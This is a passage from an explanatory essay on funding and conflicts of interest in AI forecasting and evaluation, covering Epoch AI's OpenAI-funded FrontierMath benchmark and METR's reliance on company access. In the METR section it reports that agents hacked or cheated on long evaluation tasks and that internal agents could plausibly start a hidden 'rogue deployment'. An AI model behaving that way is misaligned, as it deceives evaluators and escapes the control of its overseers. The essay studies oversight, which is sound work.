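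Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers could tell which kinds of disagreement the funder would reward. He said that the winners of the 2023 contest argued for later dates or lower risk, and most of them did. Schukraft says that the judges did not endorse every conclusion. Open Philanthropy was already more worried about AI than most experts, so it may have received more good essays arguing for less concern. Checking this would require comparing the winners with the other 129 entries.

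Yudkowsky extended the suspicion to superforecasters, whose predictions about AI had been too cautious. One commenter replied that they would have made bolder predictions if they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy. Cotra's report had predicted billion-dollar training runs by 2025, while superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected the largest in 2024 to cost $35 million. Yudkowsky accepted that he should give more weight to the possibility that the superforecasters had made an honest mistake.

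### Disagreement among staff and grantees

Luke Muehlhauser, who handled the main Hypermind contract, denies that Open Philanthropy had a single view. Writing on the Effective Altruism Forum as lukeprog, he says that, based on his own reasoning alone, he has thought since 2010 that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, but that he is less certain when he takes other people's opinions into account. He also says that AI staff often disagreed about which grants to recommend and never decided by majority vote.

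Yudkowsky had said in advance that tolerance of dissent would not impress him unless the dissenters controlled money. Muehlhauser partly meets this test, since he worked on AI grants. His account does not show how much grant money was allocated based on his view rather than Cotra's.

Grantees may also worry about offending Open Philanthropy's donors. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post guessed that public criticism of Moskovitz or Good Ventures would make a grant less likely, even though Open Philanthropy's staff were willing to work with their own critics. Muehlhauser's examples of staff and grantees criticizing AI companies show some independence from those companies, but they don't show independence from the donor.

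The Forecasting Research Institute is better evidence that grantees could disagree with the funder about AI. It published results that contradicted Open Philanthropy's worldview in 2023, won a prize for them, and still received its largest grant two years later. Epoch AI can also choose its own projects, because most of its money is general support. This freedom has an unwritten limit, because Coefficient Giving already knew that Epoch AI studied the speed of AI progress and might not have funded an equally talented organization that studied something else.

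The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario has AI advancing much faster than Cotra expected, got its largest known grant from Jaan Tallinn's fund. But Open Philanthropy's research also influenced its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. He recalls replacing the assumptions in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. He credits the model with changing his mind about when AGI would arrive, though Yudkowsky thought it was too flawed to be worth adjusting.

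## Work commissioned by AI companies: Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Philanthropies mostly gave forecasters grants and prizes, but Epoch AI also sells work to clients. The best known is OpenAI, one of the companies whose models Epoch AI measures. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder.

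Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath before OpenAI became involved. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organization approached several possible funders for the full version before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical advice. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to write.

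### The launch of o3

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2 percent of FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent. The same day, Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the connection became public through this footnote.

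The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers. A post on the forum LessWrong then reported that the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role, and that most had expected only Epoch AI to use their work. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that the organization should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score but wrote that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

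### What the contract gave OpenAI

In January 2025 Epoch AI published the main terms. It could test any company's model on the 300 problems and publish the score, so it had editorial independence over its results. But OpenAI owned the problems, and Epoch AI needed its written permission to share them or their answers with anyone else. So a rival such as Google could not buy the same access from Epoch AI, and an outside mathematician could not check the full set, unless OpenAI agreed.

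Access to the problems and answers let OpenAI test unreleased models itself, as often as it liked. This can be an advantage even if the problems never enter a model's training data. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a model, tests them all and releases the one with the highest score. If every version has an independent 25 percent chance of solving each of 290 problems, the best of the 20 will score about 30 percent on average, purely by luck. If some versions really are better at mathematics, the company can also use the scores to decide which training methods to keep. A rival that learns its score only after a launch can't use the benchmark to make these choices.

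The secrecy clause required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch AI asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 launch. For several weeks, readers could not know that a company with a stake in the scores had paid for the test.

The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it did not name the company, so the contract does not fully explain why they were uninformed about the funding. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, writes that the organization told only the contributors who explicitly asked about funding. A mathematician who was happy to help measure AI, but not to help one company improve its models, could not decide whether to take part on that basis without knowing who the client was.

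OpenAI also promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, although outsiders would still have struggled to check it because they cannot inspect the training data. A promise about training also does not obviously cover using scores to choose between versions of a model.

An OpenAI employee later addressed both concerns in statements collected by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee wrote that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1, and had not trained on data derived from it or aimed at it. The employee also wrote that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it fixed the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. If this is accurate, o3 gained nothing from the access. The statements do not cover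 later models, and they come from an employee of OpenAI, which has the most to gain if people believe them.

### What a held-out set can verify

A held-out set is a part of a test whose questions or answers the model's developer has not seen. If a model does much better on the rest of the test, it may have learned the answers to that part rather than the mathematics.

Besiroglu's first comments gave the impression that Epoch AI already had such a set, but Glazer explained that his team was still developing it. Epoch AI then announced that it was finalizing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

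The economist Paul Romer thought withholding only the solutions was useless. He pointed out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, or pay the people who wrote them. Even at three days per problem, a high estimate for this part of the benchmark, one mathematician could finish in 150 working days. For Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also commissioned, Epoch AI fixed this weakness by withholding some of the questions as well. The table, based on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, shows what OpenAI could see of the private problems before a revision in June 2026.

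| Part of the benchmark | Private problems | OpenAI has question and solution | OpenAI has question only | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (the original set) | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

Epoch AI has compared the scores of several OpenAI models on the two kinds of problem. The next table adds results from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. "Held out" means OpenAI did not have the solutions.

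| Model | Part | Score where OpenAI had solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI saw no evidence in the GPT-5.2 Pro result of overfitting, which is when a model has adapted to a particular test. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points lower on the held-out part of Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI found the difference was not statistically significant.

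That last result offers only limited reassurance because the held-out set is small. With 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly –5 to +25 points. This range is consistent with the solutions giving a model no advantage or a large one.

The Tier 4 scores raise another difficulty. The held-out problems there may simply be easier, which could hide an advantage on the others. One way around this is to compare an OpenAI model with a rival whose developer has seen none of the answers:

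D = (O₁ – O₂) – (R₁ – R₂)

O₁ and O₂ are the OpenAI model's scores on the problems with known solutions and on the held-out problems, and R₁ and R₂ are the rival's scores on the same two groups. Suppose the OpenAI model scores 25 percent on the first group and 55 percent on the second, and the rival scores 10 and 40 percent. Both do 30 points better on the held-out problems, so D is zero and the gap probably reflects difficulty. If the rival scored 10 and 60 percent instead, it would do 50 points better on the held-out problems, D would be 20 points, and OpenAI's access would look more suspicious. Epoch AI's posts on these three records give separate scores only for OpenAI's models.

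Even a large, fully hidden set would not reveal some advantages. If OpenAI used FrontierMath to find a training method that improved general mathematical reasoning, its model would do better on both seen and hidden problems. The higher scores would reflect real ability, but OpenAI would have received help that its rivals did not.

A held-out set also could not settle what happened in December 2024, unless Epoch AI could test the same version of o3 with the same amount of computing power. Epoch AI published its own results for the released model on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10 percent, less than half of OpenAI's figure.

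BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* attributes the gap mainly to computing power. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said at the launch that o3 passed 25 percent in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power used while answering. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December. A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap, scoring 11 percent in Epoch AI's test and higher in OpenAI's. An Epoch AI researcher quoted in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* could only guess what mixture of extra computing and other techniques produced the higher score. Readers who thought a product they could soon use would score 25 percent were misled, but these gaps do not show that OpenAI trained on the answers.

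### The audit of 2026

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers finished checking, Epoch AI released a second version on June 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original 350.

Epoch AI's client list includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026, so OpenAI probably paid for at least part of this work. The corrections do not seem to have favored OpenAI's models. According to the June 12 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all models scored higher on the new version and their ranking changed little. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, came first with 87 percent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 percent on Tier 4.

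The corrections also provide a rough check for memorization. Where the old answer was wrong, a model that had memorized it would have scored a point on the first version but not on the second. If OpenAI's models had memorized many such answers, they should have fallen in the ranking. The check is weak because some of the errors may have been in the wording of the problems rather than the answers.

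FrontierMath is now almost too easy to be useful. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 percent on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems. The best Anthropic models in the same comparison scored 87.8 percent. By September 12, AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

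### New rules and new benchmarks

Epoch AI promised in January 2025 to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish the same information. In June it added that it would own its future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access, either by publishing a benchmark or by letting any company use it for a fee. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath under its earlier contract, and Epoch AI now discloses this on the benchmark's page.

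FrontierMath also received philanthropic money. In March 2025, two months after Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI owned the problems, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $70,000 to improve the benchmark. A better benchmark helps the public understand AI, but the improvements were also valuable to OpenAI.

Two newer benchmarks avoid much of the trouble over access because they use problems that nobody had solved. One of them, FrontierMath: Open Problems, had grown to 50 problems by the end of July 2026, and AI had solved three, according to the July 31 edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The problems are public on Epoch AI's website. OpenAI paid for work on a verifier for this benchmark in 2026, but there was no list of answers for it to buy.

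The other benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), consists of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The problems and the code that runs the test are public. Each of five models got one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models, two of them Anthropic's, solved none.

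Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra many more attempts, with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. All the attempts together used over $220,000 of computing, and the announcement does not identify who paid for it. Epoch AI stated clearly that the extra attempts did not count toward the score. The extra attempts gave OpenAI's model, but not Anthropic's, a chance to produce newsworthy mathematics, although it was natural to concentrate on the only model that had solved anything.

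### Other paying clients

Epoch AI publishes a list of its clients but may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The table shows the AI companies and investors on the list.

| Client | Period | Work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024–26 | FrontierMath, the data audit and the verifier |
| Google DeepMind | 2024–26 | Joint report, model evaluations, and a test of a mathematics system on FrontierMath |
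| Anthropic | 2024 | Small pilot for a new benchmark |
| xAI | 2025 | Model evaluations |
| Blitzy | 2025 | Software engineering evaluations |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | 2025 | Research on trends in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error |
| Bridgewater Associates | 2025–26 | Consultations |

Epoch AI also works for clients on demand. *Work with our experts* advertises data center monitoring and a retainer that gives clients answers within 24 hours. Some customers get private reports that apply Epoch AI's findings to their own plans, but the data behind those reports usually become public. This is more open than the Institute for the Future, which reserved its main forecast for members. However, an investment firm can still pay for a conclusion that other readers have to work out for themselves.

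In 2025, Epoch AI listed five questions that it asks before accepting a client: whether the project will improve its understanding of AI, whether the client makes important decisions about AI, whether Epoch AI can publish the work, whether it will learn from the client, and whether the price is good. It has since added a sixth, on whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donations do not subsidize companies.

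These are considerations to weigh, not conditions every project must meet. The FrontierMath contract would have done well on most of them. Epoch AI and the public learned a lot about AI from it, the client was making important decisions, and Epoch AI could publish the scores. The separate promise to disclose sponsors and data access addresses what went wrong. Herman Kahn also said the Hudson Institute took only contracts that left it enough freedom, but outsiders could not check this against a published list of clients.

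Having several competing clients gives Epoch AI some protection against bias toward any one of them, since favoring OpenAI would annoy Google DeepMind. It gives less protection against a bias that all of them would welcome, such as overstating how fast AI is improving. Investors could gain from accurate bad news as well as good, so they may help offset that bias.

### The departure to Mechanize

By June 2025 Besiroglu, also a co-founder of Epoch AI, had left with three other employees to start Mechanize, which creates data for training AI to automate work. Epoch AI had piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, so the two organizations needed similar skills.

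A donor who supported Epoch AI out of concern about AI could reasonably object that the money had trained people who went on to speed up AI. Employees may also have a conflict of interest before they leave, since anyone who hopes to sell training data to AI companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them while still measuring their models. Epoch AI's questions about clients do not cover this conflict, and no evidence suggests that it influenced the FrontierMath contract or any result.

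Sevilla replied that Epoch AI was neutral on whether faster AI progress would be good, that its staff disagreed about this, and that it was natural for some of them to leave for other projects. Another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Sevilla added that Epoch AI might negotiate a fair price with departing staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

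His examples show that Epoch AI did not produce only founders of companies that speed up automation. A donor who thinks faster automation is harmful could still object, because Epoch AI openly accepts projects that advance AI if their main purpose is public understanding. Such a donor disagrees with Epoch AI's mission, and better conflict-of-interest rules would not resolve that disagreement.

### A biased result or a damaged reputation?

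The evidence that the benchmark was biased is weak. OpenAI's models did not do better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had seen, an Anthropic model led the corrected benchmark in June 2026, and the original errors had lowered every company's scores. But these findings all concern models released after o3. For o3, readers still have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of when it downloaded the problems and chose the model.

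Romer put little trust in OpenAI's word. Glazer had argued that the company had no incentive to lie about its score, presumably because people would find out. Romer answered that even a short-lived lie could benefit the company if it used the time to gain an unbeatable lead over its competitors. He is right that the risk of exposure does not guarantee honesty, but an incentive to lie is not evidence of a lie. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. Three months later Epoch AI published its own score for o3, which was much lower than OpenAI's. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Epoch AI had lost the freedom to embarrass its client.

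The damage to Epoch AI's reputation is easier to establish, but it was limited. Sevilla conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind nevertheless paid for a test on the benchmark in 2026, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) still charts the scores, with a note about OpenAI's funding. Epoch AI's main donor also renewed its support three months after the January disclosure.

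Much of this damage was avoidable. OpenAI could have paid for the same 300 problems under its own name from the start, and the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part knowing who was paying. Readers would still have had reason to ask about access to the answers, but they would have known to ask before o3's score made headlines. Epoch AI's independence can still look doubtful. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes an Epoch AI researcher, Greg Burnham, who calls the moment the "end of one era, start of another." He may well be right, but OpenAI has paid his employer and is using his words to advertise its model.

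## Company access in place of company money: METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that investigates whether the developers of the most advanced AI are on track to lose control of it. Unlike Epoch AI, which sells some of its work to AI companies, METR takes no money from them. It still depends on the companies because they control most of what it studies, and much of the evidence is in models they haven't released and records they don't publish.

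### The time horizon

METR is best known among forecasters for a measure called the time horizon. Its researchers collect computer tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They give these tasks to AI agents, models that can operate a computer and carry out many steps on their own. Agents tend to succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, because the four hours refer to the time a skilled person would need.

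In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. As a formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/7)

H₀ is the starting horizon, and t is the number of months since the start. At this rate, the horizon doubles a little over ten times in six years, growing by a factor of about 1,250.

The formula lets a forecaster calculate when AI could do a certain job. Suppose agents have a horizon of one hour, and a forecaster thinks they will change an industry once they can handle a 40-hour project. Getting there takes 5.3 doublings, which is about 37 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 21 months if it doubles every four. An ordinary benchmark can't support this calculation for long, because its scores stop at 100 percent. The AI Futures Project extrapolated time horizons in the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls METR's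 graph the most watched measure of AI progress.

By mid-2026 the measure had become hard to rely on. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the result depended heavily on how the researchers detected and treated certain runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a likely source of such difficulty: agents had hacked the test or otherwise cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

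In an invented example, an agent seems to complete six of ten 20-hour tasks, but it cheated on two of the six. If the researchers count those two runs as successes, its success rate is 60 percent and its horizon is above 20 hours. If they count them as failures, the rate is 40 percent and the horizon is below 20 hours. If they discard them, the agent completed four of eight tasks and its horizon is exactly 20 hours.

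Rapid progress has made AI capabilities harder to measure. METR found that agents now complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when success is easy to check, but they do much worse at work that needs strategic judgment. A headline on METR's home page in late 2026 describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The seven-month doubling therefore describes the years up to 2025, and a forecaster who extends it to 2027 can no longer easily check it against new models.

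METR has since used other evidence, some of it from the companies. In November 2026 it estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using Anthropic's own version of an index that Epoch AI had built from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Such a guess requires knowing how a company's staff use AI, which public benchmarks don't show.

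### Donors and employees' gifts

METR got its first large grant through the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organization TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced in October 2024 that the group had raised about $38 million for Canary, a project to develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities, including about $17 million for METR. METR's partner on Canary was RAND, which now studies how people might misuse AI. The Audacious Project's members include the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, and that year it also supported school meals and the Great Barrier Reef. METR had therefore found a large source of money outside the small group of funders that pays for most AI forecasting.

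The table groups the other supporters that METR names.

| Kind | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Foundations and similar donors | Sijbrandij Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, Packard Foundation, LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, Astralis Foundation, Expa.org |
| Funds that pool or direct other people's money | Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Individuals | People from the trading firm Jane Street, David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field, Steve Newman |
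| Public bodies | UK AI Security Institute, European AI Office |

The European AI Office pays METR under a contract for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR describes this as a small part of its income. The UK institute appears among its donors.

This list of funders looks much more varied than Epoch AI's, and it doesn't include Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 96 percent of Epoch AI's listed donations. But METR gives no amounts and also thanks "many others", so a reader can't calculate how concentrated its donations are. One gift could be larger than the rest combined. A critic alleges in a post on X (Bass, 2026) that METR's funders depend on the value of Anthropic shares. A list of names isn't enough to confirm or refute this.

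METR has tightened its rule on gifts from people who work at AI companies. In 2025 it was open to donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. By 2026, METR's *Why donate?* ruled out any donation "made by or at the direction of" an employee of a frontier AI company, which also covers money that an employee asks a charitable fund to send.

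The old limit was generous enough to let an organization get 40 percent of its income from employees of the companies it assessed, even though many of those employees would own shares in their employer. The new rule removes this conflict but limits METR's funding, and METR has to compete with AI companies' pay to recruit researchers. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work (risk assessment, capabilities and monitoring) could use about $5 million in 2026. At that rate, METR's whole share of the Audacious grant would fund all three for little more than a year.

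### Free tokens and unreleased models

METR does accept in-kind support. AI companies give it what it calls significant free tokens, the units of text by which they charge for using their models. METR uses the tokens for evaluations, other research and engineering, so they partly subsidize its ordinary work. METR doesn't say how much they are worth. For comparison, Epoch AI's repeated attempts at Erdős problems with a single model used more than $220,000 of computing.

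Free tokens could also influence which models researchers study. If one company gives a researcher unlimited use of its model and another charges full price, she will probably run more experiments on the first company's model.

A donor could pay METR's bills, but money can't replace the access that companies provide to models before release, to the models' unedited reasoning, and to internal records. Only Anthropic can supply Anthropic's records, for example, and it can withhold them from an evaluator no matter how many donors the evaluator has.

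Access also restricts what METR's staff may say. As of February 2026, METR's confidentiality rules divide information into six levels, and researchers refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff may comment on a company using only public information. Outside official communications, they should also avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company has a model close to doing a certain task. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model counts as a possible accidental disclosure.

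One of METR's rules cautions staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside knowledge. This is sensible because a bet could leak a secret, but it means that some of the best-informed people in the field stay out of public forecasts on the questions they know most about. METR's technical staff now includes Ajeya Cotra. Her 2020 report forecast when transformative AI would arrive, and anyone could read it and redo its calculations.

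### The Frontier Risk Report

METR itself described the effects of this dependence. In February and March 2026, it examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and supervised them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which non-public facts it could reveal, METR wrote a public report about the industry.

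METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reached a conclusion that was uncomfortable for all four companies. It found that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also found that the agents could not have made one hard to shut down, though METR expected this to change within months.

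METR described the weaknesses of the arrangement alongside its findings. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. The companies could also redact or anonymize non-public facts about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgment it called subjective, so it left out some interesting supporting details without a note.

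Silent exit can mislead readers even if no one alters the report and everything in it is true. If six companies join such an exercise and the two with the worst results leave, the published report covers only the other four, and the industry looks safer than it is. The option also gives a company bargaining power, because it can leave and withdraw all its evidence if METR resists a redaction.

The need for good relations with the companies also affected METR's own choices. It writes that it set "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main assessment. A company with unusually poor safeguards would have benefited from the lack of comparisons, since the report's main conclusion applied to its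 rivals as well.

METR nevertheless stands by its conclusions. It states that, except where noted, the public version omits nothing important to those conclusions, and it describes the claims it dropped as weak or marginal. The companies had no right to approve the report. They saw a draft one week before publication, as notice, and METR made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

These are good reasons, although the first two depend on METR's judgment about evidence that nobody else can see. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing and would bias a report only if METR kept equally weak claims that favored the companies. Outsiders can't check for this because they don't have the drafts. In the 1968 civil defense audit, by contrast, Congress's auditors could read the correspondence of both the Hudson Institute and its client.

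The lack of an approval right was an improvement. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports to the company for review and approval. A company with that right can delay a report it dislikes, and an evaluator who knows this may write more cautiously. The requirement had not always done visible damage. After METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted, including details of a checklist and some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

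The gain did not extend to all of METR's work. Before METR could publish its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, about a month after the Frontier Risk Report, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to review and approve the post. METR disclosed this requirement in the post's first lines.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. The company argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would let outsiders study the material and report their conclusions. It also wanted evaluators to be independent, which included owning no Anthropic shares.

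Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto what they publish. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Access is narrower than at Anthropic. METR's first assessment covers one training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind at the time. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Goodfire works mainly for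 OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish some findings. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Apollo Research, an AI safety organization started by a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and has explained the terms of its access in the most detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

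The table compares these terms with the two earlier arrangements.

| Work | Could the company block publication? | What could it redact? | What could the evaluator tell readers about the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | No, but it could leave silently beforehand | Any non-public information about itself | Redactions that METR thought highly relevant |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Yes, OpenAI had to approve the post | Anything, in effect | That OpenAI's approval was required |
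| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic (November 2026) | No | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (from November 2026) | No, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavorable | How redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions |

The ban on redacting a finding just because it is unfavorable will be hard to enforce. Embarrassing facts about how a company trains its models are usually also confidential, so the company can nearly always give an acceptable reason for redacting them. The evaluator's right to describe the effect of a redaction is probably more useful, because the evaluator can exercise it without proving the company's motive.

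OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought the program fell far short of that promise. An assessor whose agreement covers only one training run can't follow a suspicion into other projects, as an employee could, even if the problem started there.

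### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's November study of Anthropic shows how much a company can remove from a report even without a veto. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied data on computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

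Anthropic said the redacted information could speed up other AI developers. People who worry about a race between AI companies may find this a good reason for secrecy, but any company would say something similar to protect its trade secrets. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and METR wrote that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Another analyst might have estimated 1.5 rather than 2 from the same documents, and readers can't check the estimate without seeing the redacted evidence.

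Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the redactions. On December 4 the company's head for the UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report's conclusions. That agreement is weak evidence about METR's independence, because Amodei had been warning about fast progress since September and the finding supported his warnings.

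METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a better test, because there METR judged the company's own claims. In March, Anthropic let METR read an unredacted version of one such report, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the redactions as well as the argument. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

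The correction was mild, but METR was correcting the company that had given it access, and it needed the private report to do so. People who read only the public version could not have known how close Anthropic's own estimate was to two.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the new terms, firmly concludes that it is not. The article quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's comment on the August figure shows only that these ties did not stop it from correcting Anthropic on one point. They could still influence other decisions, such as which redactions to contest, and METR would still fail a strict test of independence in appearance.

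Gyges also objected that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke. The October terms did not change that. In 1962 RAND could threaten to close because the Air Force needed its work, but a reader of METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does. METR's position has improved slightly since then, because Anthropic has made a public promise and signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. However, both Anthropic and OpenAI can choose among several evaluators, and either could replace METR with a more lenient one. It would have to do so publicly, whereas a company could have left the spring exercise without outsiders knowing it had taken part.

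## Donors with stakes in AI companies and attacks on forecasters' motives

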